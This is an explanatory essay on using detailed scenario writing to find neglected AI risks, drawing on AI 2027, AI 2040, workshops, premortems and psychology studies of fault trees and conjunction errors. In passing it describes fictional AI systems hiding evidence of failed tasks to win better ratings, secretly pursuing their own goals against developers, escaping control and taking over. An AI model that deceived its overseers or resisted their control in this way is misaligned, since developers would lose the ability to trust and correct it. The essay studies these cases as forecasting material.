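# Detailed scenario writing as a way to find neglected AI risks

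## What AI scenarios are, and what it means for one to reveal a neglected risk

An AI scenario is a concrete account of one way AI development could go, with actors and a sequence of events. For example, a company might train a new model, a foreign intelligence service might steal it, and a president might then have to decide whether to shut down the company's data centers. Most writing about the future of AI is less specific. Someone can argue in an essay that AI will enrich everyone, or kill everyone, without saying what happens in any particular month.

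Think tanks, a British government office, an investment research firm and several groups of AI researchers have published AI scenarios in the last few years. Many of them wrote to persuade, but some also expected to learn something. Someone who has to write down what each actor does next can't easily skip a step that is hard to explain, and may find a problem there that people missed when arguing in general terms. If this happens often, scenario writing is a way to find neglected risks, though scenarios may still be worth writing for other reasons if it happens rarely.

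### Four ways to describe the future

A narrative forecast is a single scenario that the author offers as a best guess. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small research group. *AI 2027* describes an American company that automates its own AI research.

Exploratory scenarios describe several contrasting futures without predicting which will happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to a sudden take-off, and does not assess how likely each one is. Scenario planning means testing a policy against every future in such a set. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, recommends it as a complement to forecasting, partly because AI experts disagree so widely that no single forecast deserves much trust.

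A probability forecast assigns a number to a defined event and needs no story. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In a tabletop exercise, people play the roles of governments, companies or AI systems, and an umpire decides what follows from their moves. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) combines observations from 26 such games at the research organization RAND, in which AI severely disrupts the economy.

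Readers often mistake a narrative forecast for a probability forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it an even chance) were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the team's material as a readable story, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The mismatch arises because a story has to follow one path, and a sentence in which the United States nationalizes an AI company with 38% probability would not work as narrative.

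People can still grade a narrative forecast afterwards. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress on the measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Nobody could grade the five British scenarios this way, because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all of them.

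Some prominent scenarios fit none of these four types. *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a single detailed story in which the AI Futures Project recommends policies it does not expect governments to adopt, and predicts what would happen if they did. *Europe 2031* (2026), by Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and colleagues, follows two fictional characters through Europe's decline, which the authors explicitly say they are not predicting. Vignettes, which are short scenarios that people usually write for others to criticize, also fall outside the four types. The procedure in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was to write a draft, ask for comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the complaints died down.

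### Terms from AI research

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work about as well as people can. The boundary is vague, so careful authors tend to use a scale instead. The Government Office for Science uses three levels for 2030: AI that outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, AI that matches most humans at most of them, and AI that outperforms experts at virtually all of them. Most uses of "AGI" fall between the second and third levels. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI, as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

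A misaligned system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern AI models on examples and feedback instead of programming their behavior line by line. They can write down the conduct they want and train a model toward it, but they cannot reliably check whether the model has adopted the intended aims or has only learned to do well on the tests. *AI 2027* gives a mild example in which the fictional model Agent-1, during staged demonstrations, hides evidence that it failed at a task so that it will get a better rating.

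Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside the company, before or without public release. It matters because customers, journalists and most regulators only see released products. A company might also have good commercial reasons not to release its best model, if the model is more valuable for doing research than as a product.

That leads to the intelligence explosion, the rapidly accelerating AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. A model helps its developers find better training methods, which produce a stronger model that helps even more. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

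People disagree about whether the loop would keep accelerating. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and sceptics expect a shortage of it to hold back progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander gives the team's reply that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips and that many such small gains compound.

### Discovery, specification and amplification

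People who write scenarios describe their purpose in different ways. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a short reference entry by Dakara and Pfau on the Alignment Forum, says that such stories often serve to make abstract risks more tangible and relatable. Stories used this way explain risks that somebody already knows about. AI Impacts wanted more from its vignettes, hoping to check whether abstract views about AI have any plausible concrete version and to notice recurring themes that deserve wider thought.

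A scenario can do three different things. Discovery is raising a problem nobody had stated before. Specification is turning a problem known in the abstract into steps, actors and decisions that someone can work on. Amplification is bringing an already stated problem to more people, or to more powerful ones.

*AI 2027*'s treatment of AI reasoning is a fair example of specification. Researchers had long worried that humans would be unable to tell what advanced AI systems are thinking. In the story, a particular company has to choose, at a particular time, between letting its models reason and communicate in streams of numbers that no human can read and accepting weaker models that keep to English. Alexander hopes that when real researchers face this choice, they will remember how it went in the story.

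The readership of the same work is the obvious example of amplification. US Vice President JD Vance says he read it, which Pearl (2026) notes with some alarm in *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral*.

Authors have an interest in claiming discovery, and readers who meet a problem for the first time in a story will tend to credit the story. Four questions help to sort the cases:

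1. Had anyone stated the problem earlier, and where?
2. Does the writer report noticing it through the writing?
3. What did the scenario add in detail?
4. What did people do differently afterwards?

The first question requires a fairly strict standard for what counts as the same problem. An earlier text should count if it describes the mechanism, even in a sentence or two, but not if it only shares the theme. For example, a ​general warning that AI could be dangerous should not count as an earlier description of every specific way it could be.

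The second depends on testimony, which is often hard to interpret. Alexander's list of things learned from *AI 2027* covers a dozen or so topics on which working on the project changed a co-author's mind. But the project also included a survey of AI researchers, separate studies of computing power and security, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people, and any of these could have caused the changes. A report that a specific gap appeared while drafting a specific passage is much stronger evidence than a general statement that writing was instructive.

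On the third, a detail counts if it changes what someone could do. A character's name doesn't do that, but the order of two events might, as might the number of months between them or the need for one official to sign off on something.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies. That is more evidence of use than most scenarios have, but it doesn't show whether any department then changed a policy. Vance read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show whether any policy changed either.

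The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) describes how the group drafted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing about the agreement, they realized that a robust one would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added a crash program to build it earlier in the story, and they say the episode changed their policy priorities.

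The answer to the second question is clearly yes, and the report supporting it is unusually specific. The answer to the first undermines the claim to discovery, because arms-control negotiators have dealt with verification for decades, and the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit had published a scheme for verifying rules on large AI training runs in 2023. The story added that the program has to start well before the negotiations that depend on it. On the fourth question, the group changed its own agenda, and *AI 2040* came out with a supplement on verification. This case counts as specification because the writers learned something the field already knew, which is still a real benefit of the method.

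### Neglected by whom, and when

A risk can be neglected in one place and well known in another, so calling it neglected means little without saying by whom and when. *Europe 2031* sets out to explain what Silicon Valley sees and Europe does not. By its own account, European leaders were neglecting the problem in June 2026, while it was already familiar in San Francisco. The scenario neither identifies a new problem nor claims to.

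Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an investment memo written in February 2026 but dated June 2028, is a less clear case. Citrini describes its subject as "relatively underexplored". In the story, as Fortune (2026) summarizes it, AI displaces white-collar workers on a large scale, US unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38%. But British officials had listed labor displacement among the uncertainties in their 2023 scenarios, and economists have argued about automation and jobs for much longer. The claim is more plausible if it means that stock-market investors have neglected the narrower problem the memo starts from, which is that AI could succeed as well as its backers hope and make the market fall as a result.

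Whether a risk counts as neglected depends just as much on the date. In April 2025, the idea that AI was speeding up AI research inside a leading company appeared mostly in forecasts. By November 2026, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues then used these estimates in their own forecast. A writer who raises the subject now can hardly claim that specialists have overlooked it. To judge a scenario fairly, one has to consider what its intended readers could have found in print when it appeared.

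Neglecting a topic is also different from neglecting a way of thinking about it. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo complained that too few people think about superintelligence at all, and that only a very small group does so through concrete stories. The second complaint could be true even of a risk with a large academic literature.

Scenarios can also be useful for spreading knowledge of a risk that has already been discovered. If thirty specialists understand a danger but no government has heard of it, informing one official in the relevant ministry may do more good than informing another specialist.

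### The main AI scenarios, 2019 to 2026

The list includes two research papers and two reports on tabletop exercises, because they belong to the same discussion.

- March 2019: Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", two short accounts of how humans could lose control to AI, one slow and one abrupt.
- August 2021: Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", a year-by-year narrative forecast.
- October 2021: AI Impacts' collection of vignettes, after two small writing workshops.
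- March 2022: Gwern Branwen's "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", a short story about an AI system that escapes its developers.
- 2023: five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the office published in April 2025.
- January 2025: "Gradual Disempowerment", a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on the slow loss of human influence.
- February 2025: longer stories by L Rudolf L, on the years to 2040, and Josh C, on an AI takeover within two years.
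- February 2025: Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, on 43 games of the tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising.
- April 2025: *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast with two endings.
- April 2025: "AI-Enabled Coups", a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power.
- 2025: "How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world", from the AI Futures Project.
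- February 2026: Citrini Research's memo on mass white-collar unemployment.
- June 2026: *Europe 2031*, on Europe's loss of influence between 2025 and 2031.
- June 2026: *AI Scenarios 2030*, the second British government set.
- July 2026: *AI 2040*, on an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.
- November 2026: RAND's report on its 26 games about AI and economic disruption.
- November 2026: Snyder (2026), in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030*, for business leaders.

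## How a detailed AI scenario is written, step by step

The basic procedure is to write the scenario one year at a time, treating the years already written as if they had happened. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then built a history of 2023 on it, and continued up to 2026. The goal was the most realistic path Kokotajlo could manage, meaning that Kokotajlo could think of no other path that was as detailed and clearly more plausible.

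Treating earlier periods as fact keeps the writer consistent. If a company in the story spends all its money on data centers in 2023, it can't buy a competitor in 2024. The writer also has to ask at every step what each actor would do, given what has just happened. In *AI 2027*, for example, the leading American company has a model by early 2026 that makes its research about 50% faster. A thief would get nearly the same speedup, so Chinese intelligence has a reason to steal the model. But the theft might work only once, because the company would notice and tighten its security. The Chinese leadership therefore has to decide whether to take this model or wait for a better one, a question that doesn't come up when someone says only that AI companies need better security.

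Kokotajlo warns that most storytellers start with an ending and arrange the events to reach it, whereas real events aren't arranged to entertain anyone or win an argument. A writer who has already decided that an AI will escape can make the security team inattentive, and so never work out whether an alert team would have stopped it. Writing forwards, from each event to the next, can lead to an ending the author didn't expect. In 2021 Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about 2029, but his unfinished draft for 2027 had already reached an AI takeover. Still, an author who writes forwards can have an ending in mind, and readers can't tell from the finished text.

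### Instructions from the workshops

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story for an online writing event on June 25 and 26. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to draft vignettes and revise them in response to each other's criticism. One sample criticism was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another was a question about why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Both criticisms identify a step the writer has skipped. Participants didn't need literary skill, or even realistic views to begin with, and they could come just to criticize.

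Writing the vignettes offered people a better understanding of their own views, which is a smaller benefit than finding a new risk. AI Impacts collected some of the vignettes but had no systematic method for choosing which futures people wrote about, so a topic may be missing from the collection just because nobody chose to write about it.

*Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings* (2024) describes a later event that Eli Lifland helped run. Participants wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence, and then discussed one another's work in groups of three. Each reader imagined that the early stages of someone else's scenario had come true, and said when they would then expect superintelligence. This distinguishes disagreement about what will happen next year from disagreement about what those events would mean.

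Nearly all of the 23 people who answered the feedback survey called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally got more out of the writing than the discussion. Lifland was less positive and thought the workshop mostly got people to do something they had already wanted to do. One stated aim was to bring up considerations the writers had missed, but a satisfaction survey is poor evidence that this happened.

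The worksheet *[Your name]’s AGI scenario* fits the exercise into 75 minutes. It asks participants for their best guess, as specific as time allows, and tells them not to try to entertain anyone or prove a point. They spend the first 35 minutes on the run-up to AGI, with suggested questions such as who builds it first, how far behind the others are, who finds out and how they react, and whether anyone steals it. They spend the other 40 minutes on what follows, including whether AI takes over AI research, whether countries coordinate, and what finally happens to humanity. The worksheet advises organizers to allow more time if they can.

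### Making *AI 2027*

Lifland gave the podcast AXRP a fairly full account of how AI 2027 was written (Filan, 2026, *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*). He wrote a first version in early 2024, over a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the whole draft and repeated the process.

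The team soon had to decide how likely each event should be. Always choosing the most likely outcome makes a story too normal. Lifland gives the example of a world where some extremely strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, but over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team tried to choose the most likely answer to the biggest questions, such as timing and government involvement, and to allow some stranger events elsewhere. Lifland now suspects that they allowed too few, though each one is easy for critics to attack.

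The story was written to illustrate the computing forecasts, which Dean's work supplied early and which were easy to adjust later. The forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive came later and had less influence on the story. Moving the story back a year would have required extensive rewriting, so the authors made few changes and used these forecasts mainly to explain their reasoning. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later during the writing, but the story stayed in 2027. A long scenario becomes hard to correct, so its authors may publish a version that they already believe less than when they began.

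The team also ran tabletop exercises. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, players start at April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The group considers this the last point in the story that comes anywhere close to a robust prediction. The authors had used trend lines to write the story through 2026, and the games helped most with the later part, where trend lines were no longer reliable.

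In the first ending they wrote, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. They then went back to the same branching point to write a more hopeful ending. Lifland told Filan that they tried for some time to write a slowdown that would still work if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In the hopeful ending they published, a few months are enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* says this ending still contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

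People already knew that competition makes slowing down difficult, but the authors learned from the failed drafts how much would have to change in politics before a long slowdown became believable. They later devoted a whole scenario to that problem.

After publication, the group offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have made them write the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The prizes gave people other than the invited reviewers a reason to look for mistakes, although the group still decided which alternatives were good enough. David Abecassis, who had commented on early drafts, wrote a rival branch.

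### Starting from the failure

In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and work out how it happened. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, applies this to the whole transition to AGI. Barak assumes that the transition has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and groups the possible explanations into families. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, AI might escape human control, a few people might take power, or authoritarian countries might come out ahead. The last family is the "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up. Barak guesses that this is the most likely form of a bad outcome.

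The essay includes a sketch of a hot mess:

- People blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows the construction of data centers.
- Computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients.
- Terrorists use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models.
- The best AI is now available only to the companies' own researchers and to national security agencies. Rumors spread about what it can do, and China starts a secret program of its own.
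- One side comes to believe that it has a temporary advantage, and is tempted to strike first.

Barak chooses the ending in advance, which Kokotajlo warned against, but does so openly and looks for many routes to it. Looking for many routes makes it easier to see how measures against one failure can worsen another, which an author following a single path to a single disaster could easily miss. For example, restricting the best models to trusted users might stop some terrorists but also help a small group take power.

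The weakness of writing backwards from an ending is that the writer can skip explaining how events lead to it. Barak gets from a secret arms race to the temptation of a first strike in two sentences, the second ending in an ellipsis. Someone writing forwards would have to say who orders the strike, what they expect to gain, and why the other side's nuclear weapons don't deter them.

When a scenario spells out all its steps, a critic can object to a specific one, as Barak does in Windows on Theory. Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than a story in which one AI suddenly breaks out, because its AI systems develop through a chain of improvements inside believable institutions. But Barak objects to the step where an AI secretly pursues its own long-term goals, arguing that current models' failures are usually related to the task they were given and that developers should be able to see warning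 signs if that changes.

### Testing a policy by writing a story in which it works

In 2025 the AI Futures Project proposed "scenario scrutiny" for AI policy, in which a policy's advocate tries to write a plausible scenario where the policy makes the world better. If the advocate can't, the policy probably has a serious flaw, but succeeding is much weaker evidence that the policy is good. The group compares the scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. A client should insist on seeing a blueprint, but shouldn't hire a firm just because it has one.

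The group lists six kinds of weakness that the exercise can expose.

| Weakness | Example | What the writer runs into |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applause light | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | There may be no actual plan behind the phrase |
| Bad analogy | Retraining workers, as after earlier automation | AGI can do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | Nobody has decided what to do with a one-year lead |
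| Optimistic assumptions | An international safety agreement | Countries will look for ways to break out |
| Inconsistency | A pause before the tools to verify it exist | Work on the tools has to start earlier |
| Missing what's important | Liability for AI developers | The law doesn't affect the decisive choice |

The group recommends checking for optimistic assumptions by asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. A reader commented that this fails for governments whose leaders act on whim, citing US tariffs. The group had allowed for actors who don't follow their interests, as long as the writer gives the reason. Such actors make the story harder to write, because their whims are difficult to predict and the writer can easily invent one to suit the plot.

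### A liability law in four steps

Suppose someone proposes strict liability for AI developers, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took every precaution. The AI Futures Project briefly discusses this proposal using the world of *AI 2027*, and the version below adds dates.

1. **March 2026.** Congress passes the law.
2. **February 2027.** The law works as intended. A company finds that its new model could help criminals break into hospital computers, and postpones the release because it would have to pay for the damage.
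3. **September 2027.** The company has a far stronger model, which it uses only internally and which speeds up its research fiftyfold. No customer has access to it. Nobody outside has suffered any harm, so nobody can sue.
4. **October 2027.** The company's safety researchers suspect that the model is working against them. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the managers shut the model down, they expect to lose their lead, and if they keep using it, they may lose control of it.

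The gap in the law appears in September, when the company makes the decisive choice internally, because the law only makes it pay after someone has been hurt. The threat of damages is also a weak deterrent in October, because a company that loses control of such a system may have no money left to pay, and there may be no working court to make it pay. The dates also show a possible side effect of the law. Releasing a model exposes the company to lawsuits straight away, while using it internally does not, so the company has one more reason to keep its best models to itself.

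Supporters of the law now have a specific gap to fix. They could add a duty to report powerful internal models to a regulator, or to insure them before use, and then rewrite the scenario from September onward.

They could also reject the story. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing public models would test the law in a different scenario, where the courts keep working and liability does some good. For policies that solve only part of a problem, it suggests writing a scenario in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far the author had to depart from the future they expect. A policy may therefore fail the test because of a flaw in the policy or because people disagree about the future.

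### *AI 2040*, a recommendation in story form

The AI Futures Project applied the test to its own proposal in *AI 2040*. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. As a deterrent, each side also makes sure the other can destroy its computing hardware. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Separate supplements cover places where the plan might fail, including secret AI projects, verification and the decline of the deal.

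The group suspects that few policy advocates do this because it would expose uncomfortable problems in their own proposals, and they would gain little by doing it for a rival's. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the underlying idea, an arms control deal, as old and simple, and credits the team with trying to work out how to implement it.

The objections are mostly political. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead. Plan A, the scenario's proposal, offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks Washington would refuse these concessions. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. This is a serious problem for the scenario because better verification technology doesn't remove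 it. A possible reply is that the scenario predicts only the deal's effects, not the deal itself, but it also treats the plan as plausible enough to aim for.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government in the story doesn't simply take over the AI companies. By the time of the deal, voters are alarmed about AI, and presidential candidates are trying out increasingly dramatic proposals. The government has legal powers it could use and strong political reasons to use them. The 2021 workshop invited the same kind of criticism, which in this case came after a year of work by people who recommend asking what every actor would do.

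Barak was pleasantly surprised that Plan A spreads power through open research and wide access to AI, but doubts that any pause will be easy to verify. Inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, and a developer might disguise training a new model as ordinary use of an old one. A reader on Astral Codex Ten wanted more attention to a world in which AI's self-improvement stalls or slows. A plan built around one timeline can be adapted to such a world, but that requires writing another scenario.

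### Where the procedure breaks

A detailed story needs many facts that nobody knows. *AI 2027* had to give its AI some final goal, and the one it uses was chosen from a list of possibilities as the most likely. Lifland recalls giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. On the page, this guess looks the same as a claim the writers would defend at length, so readers can spend their time attacking a detail that doesn't affect the outcome. The AI Futures Project recommends footnotes and supplements to show which details matter. A simpler check is to change a detail and see whether the next step still follows, in which case the detail was filler.

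Shared assumptions are harder to catch. People who agree with each other run out of criticisms of a draft sooner. *AI 2027* had a wider range of reviewers, including the AI sceptic Gary Marcus, though reviewers mostly respond to what is already in the draft. The 75-minute worksheet has a question about when AGI will be created but none about whether it will be, and none of its suggested questions mentions jobs, elections or courts. Twenty people could fill it in carefully and all leave out the same things. The reader who asked about a government takeover also thought that *AI 2040* relied on politicians coming to see AI and competition with China as one issue, as AI safety researchers do, when most politicians treat them as two.

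Writers also skip the steps they find hardest. When he announced *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo admitted that he had planned to continue the 2021 story to AGI and beyond, but "chickened out" and published it only up to 2026. Writers can also skip a step less visibly by letting a superintelligent AI "find a way". *AI 2027* tries to avoid this, because its writers thought it would throw away much of the project's value. But they also abandoned their more robust good ending when they couldn't make it believable, and readers of the published story had no way of knowing that the attempt had failed. A scenario writer who wants to help others find neglected problems should publish a list of the places where the draft got stuck.

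## What added detail does to judgment: omissions found and probabilities inflated

Readers of a scenario can't easily tell what it leaves out. Psychologists have measured how badly people notice omissions with a much simpler subject, a car that won't start. In other experiments, people rated a detailed account of the future as more likely than a vaguer one, although adding a detail can never make a story more likely to come true. Adding detail can therefore help scenario writers find omissions, but it can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is.

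### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into main branches, each with its own list of causes. For an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein drew a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six main branches and a seventh for all other problems. Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned version with three of the six branches missing. They all estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch in front of them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages:

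| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

If the students had noticed the gaps, they should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", the original 7.8% plus the share of the three missing branches. Instead, they gave most of the missing share to the battery, fuel system and engine. Another 26 students saw only the starting system, ignition and mischief, and put 22.7% under "all other problems" when the full tree implied 61.1%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. People asked directly how complete the tree was gave about the same answer when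 half the causes were missing, according to Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*.

Experience helped only partly. The researchers repeated the experiment with garage mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the pruned tree put 21.5% under "all other problems", but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students, though only 16 mechanics saw the pruned tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject also made smaller errors, but still didn't correct fully for what was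 missing.

Asking an expert whether a draft scenario is complete is therefore a weak check. It would probably work better to have the expert list the main problems before reading the draft, and then compare the list with the draft.

The experiment shows less about the benefits of writing, because the participants judged a tree that somebody else had drawn. It didn't test whether people who draw their own find more branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) also reports that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, whereas adding detail to the tree as a whole had only small effects. A scenario with three separate cyberattacks and one disputed election may therefore leave readers more worried about cyberattacks just because of how the author divided the story.

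### Imagining that a plan has already failed

Premortems are a more direct test, because participants have to come up with the problems themselves. Klein's *Performing a project premortem* (2007), a short article for managers, cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in support of the technique. Klein writes that people get 30% better at identifying the correct reasons for an outcome when they imagine it has already happened.

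*The premortem*, a set of online course notes, says the experiment supports a weaker claim. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the additional ones may have been bad.

Later researchers mostly measured confidence. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When they then thought of solutions, their confidence also recovered the most. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop with 53 students and a university's plan for dealing with a security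 breach. Imagining that the plan had succeeded didn't have this effect, so thinking about the future doesn't by itself explain the drop. These results suggest that premortems reduce overconfidence, but a drop in confidence doesn't show that anyone found a real flaw.

Imagining failure may also draw people's attention away from causes they can control. In the four studies in Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer's *Problems with Premortems* (2021), 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and did no more than the others to improve their results. An AI company that runs a premortem on its own project might likewise think of reckless competitors and clumsy regulators before it thinks of its own decisions.

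The best evidence that premortems find real problems comes from a 2016 study by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which *The premortem* describes. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced program managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. The researchers had based the plan on a real project, so they knew which serious risks the original planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty scored the answers. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the serious risks that the original planners had missed.

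This is close to a test of discovery, although it involved only one project and the teams had less than an hour. A scenario writer may work for a year on a subject where nobody has a list of the right answers.

Klein's own examples suggest that some premortems work instead by giving people an excuse to say what they already know. In the premortem for one military project, a team member who had been silent in earlier meetings said that the software wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that solved the problem, but they had been reluctant to mention it. Outsiders who write a scenario about an AI company can't get this benefit unless people from the company take part.

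### Why a longer story can seem more likely

The probability that two things both happen can't be higher than the probability that one of them happens. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They argue that people break it because a combination of events can fit their idea of how the world works better than one of those events alone.

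They also gave questions to 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a congress on forecasting in July 1982. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts the experiment. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one.

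To test whether people were simply using the word "probability" loosely, Tversky and Kahneman offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colors came up in a series of die rolls. Many chose a sequence that was identical to another on the list except for an extra color at the start. This was a worse bet, because the longer sequence could never come up without the shorter one coming up too.

The Polish question has another possible explanation, which is more favorable to scenarios. Each group of analysts saw only its own question, so those who didn't read about an invasion may not have considered it as a cause of a break in relations. Perhaps their estimates were therefore too low, and the other group's were about right. In that case, the added event exposed an overlooked cause, as scenario writers hope it will. But the two groups' answers still can't all be right, and a reader who sees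 only the longer story can't tell whether the shorter question led to estimates that were too low or the added detail led to estimates that were too high.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then tended to expect the result it had imagined.

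Some events are also easier to imagine than others. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which people estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. On average, they thought homicide killed almost four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed about twice as many as homicide. People generally overestimated deaths from dramatic causes and underestimated deaths from causes that kill one person at a time without making news. A writer who uses whatever comes to mind first will probably write too many attacks and too few slow declines. Detail is useful for finding problems only if the writer deliberately looks for the dull ones.

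Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* applies the conjunction rule to predictions about technology. When a futurist brings up China, Yudkowsky asks, "Where did that specific detail come from?" This is a good question for anyone estimating the probability of *AI 2027*, in which Chinese spies steal an American model. It matters less to someone whose job is to protect models, because the company's security would still be too weak if the spies came from any other capable intelligence service.

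### Tetlock's experts and the breakup of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political and economic experts. The review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes an exercise in which some of them were first asked simply whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. They then gave probabilities to a larger number of specific scenarios, which combined election results for the separatist party, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

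Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ones and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise their probabilities added up to 2.09, presumably because they saw some merit in almost every scenario.

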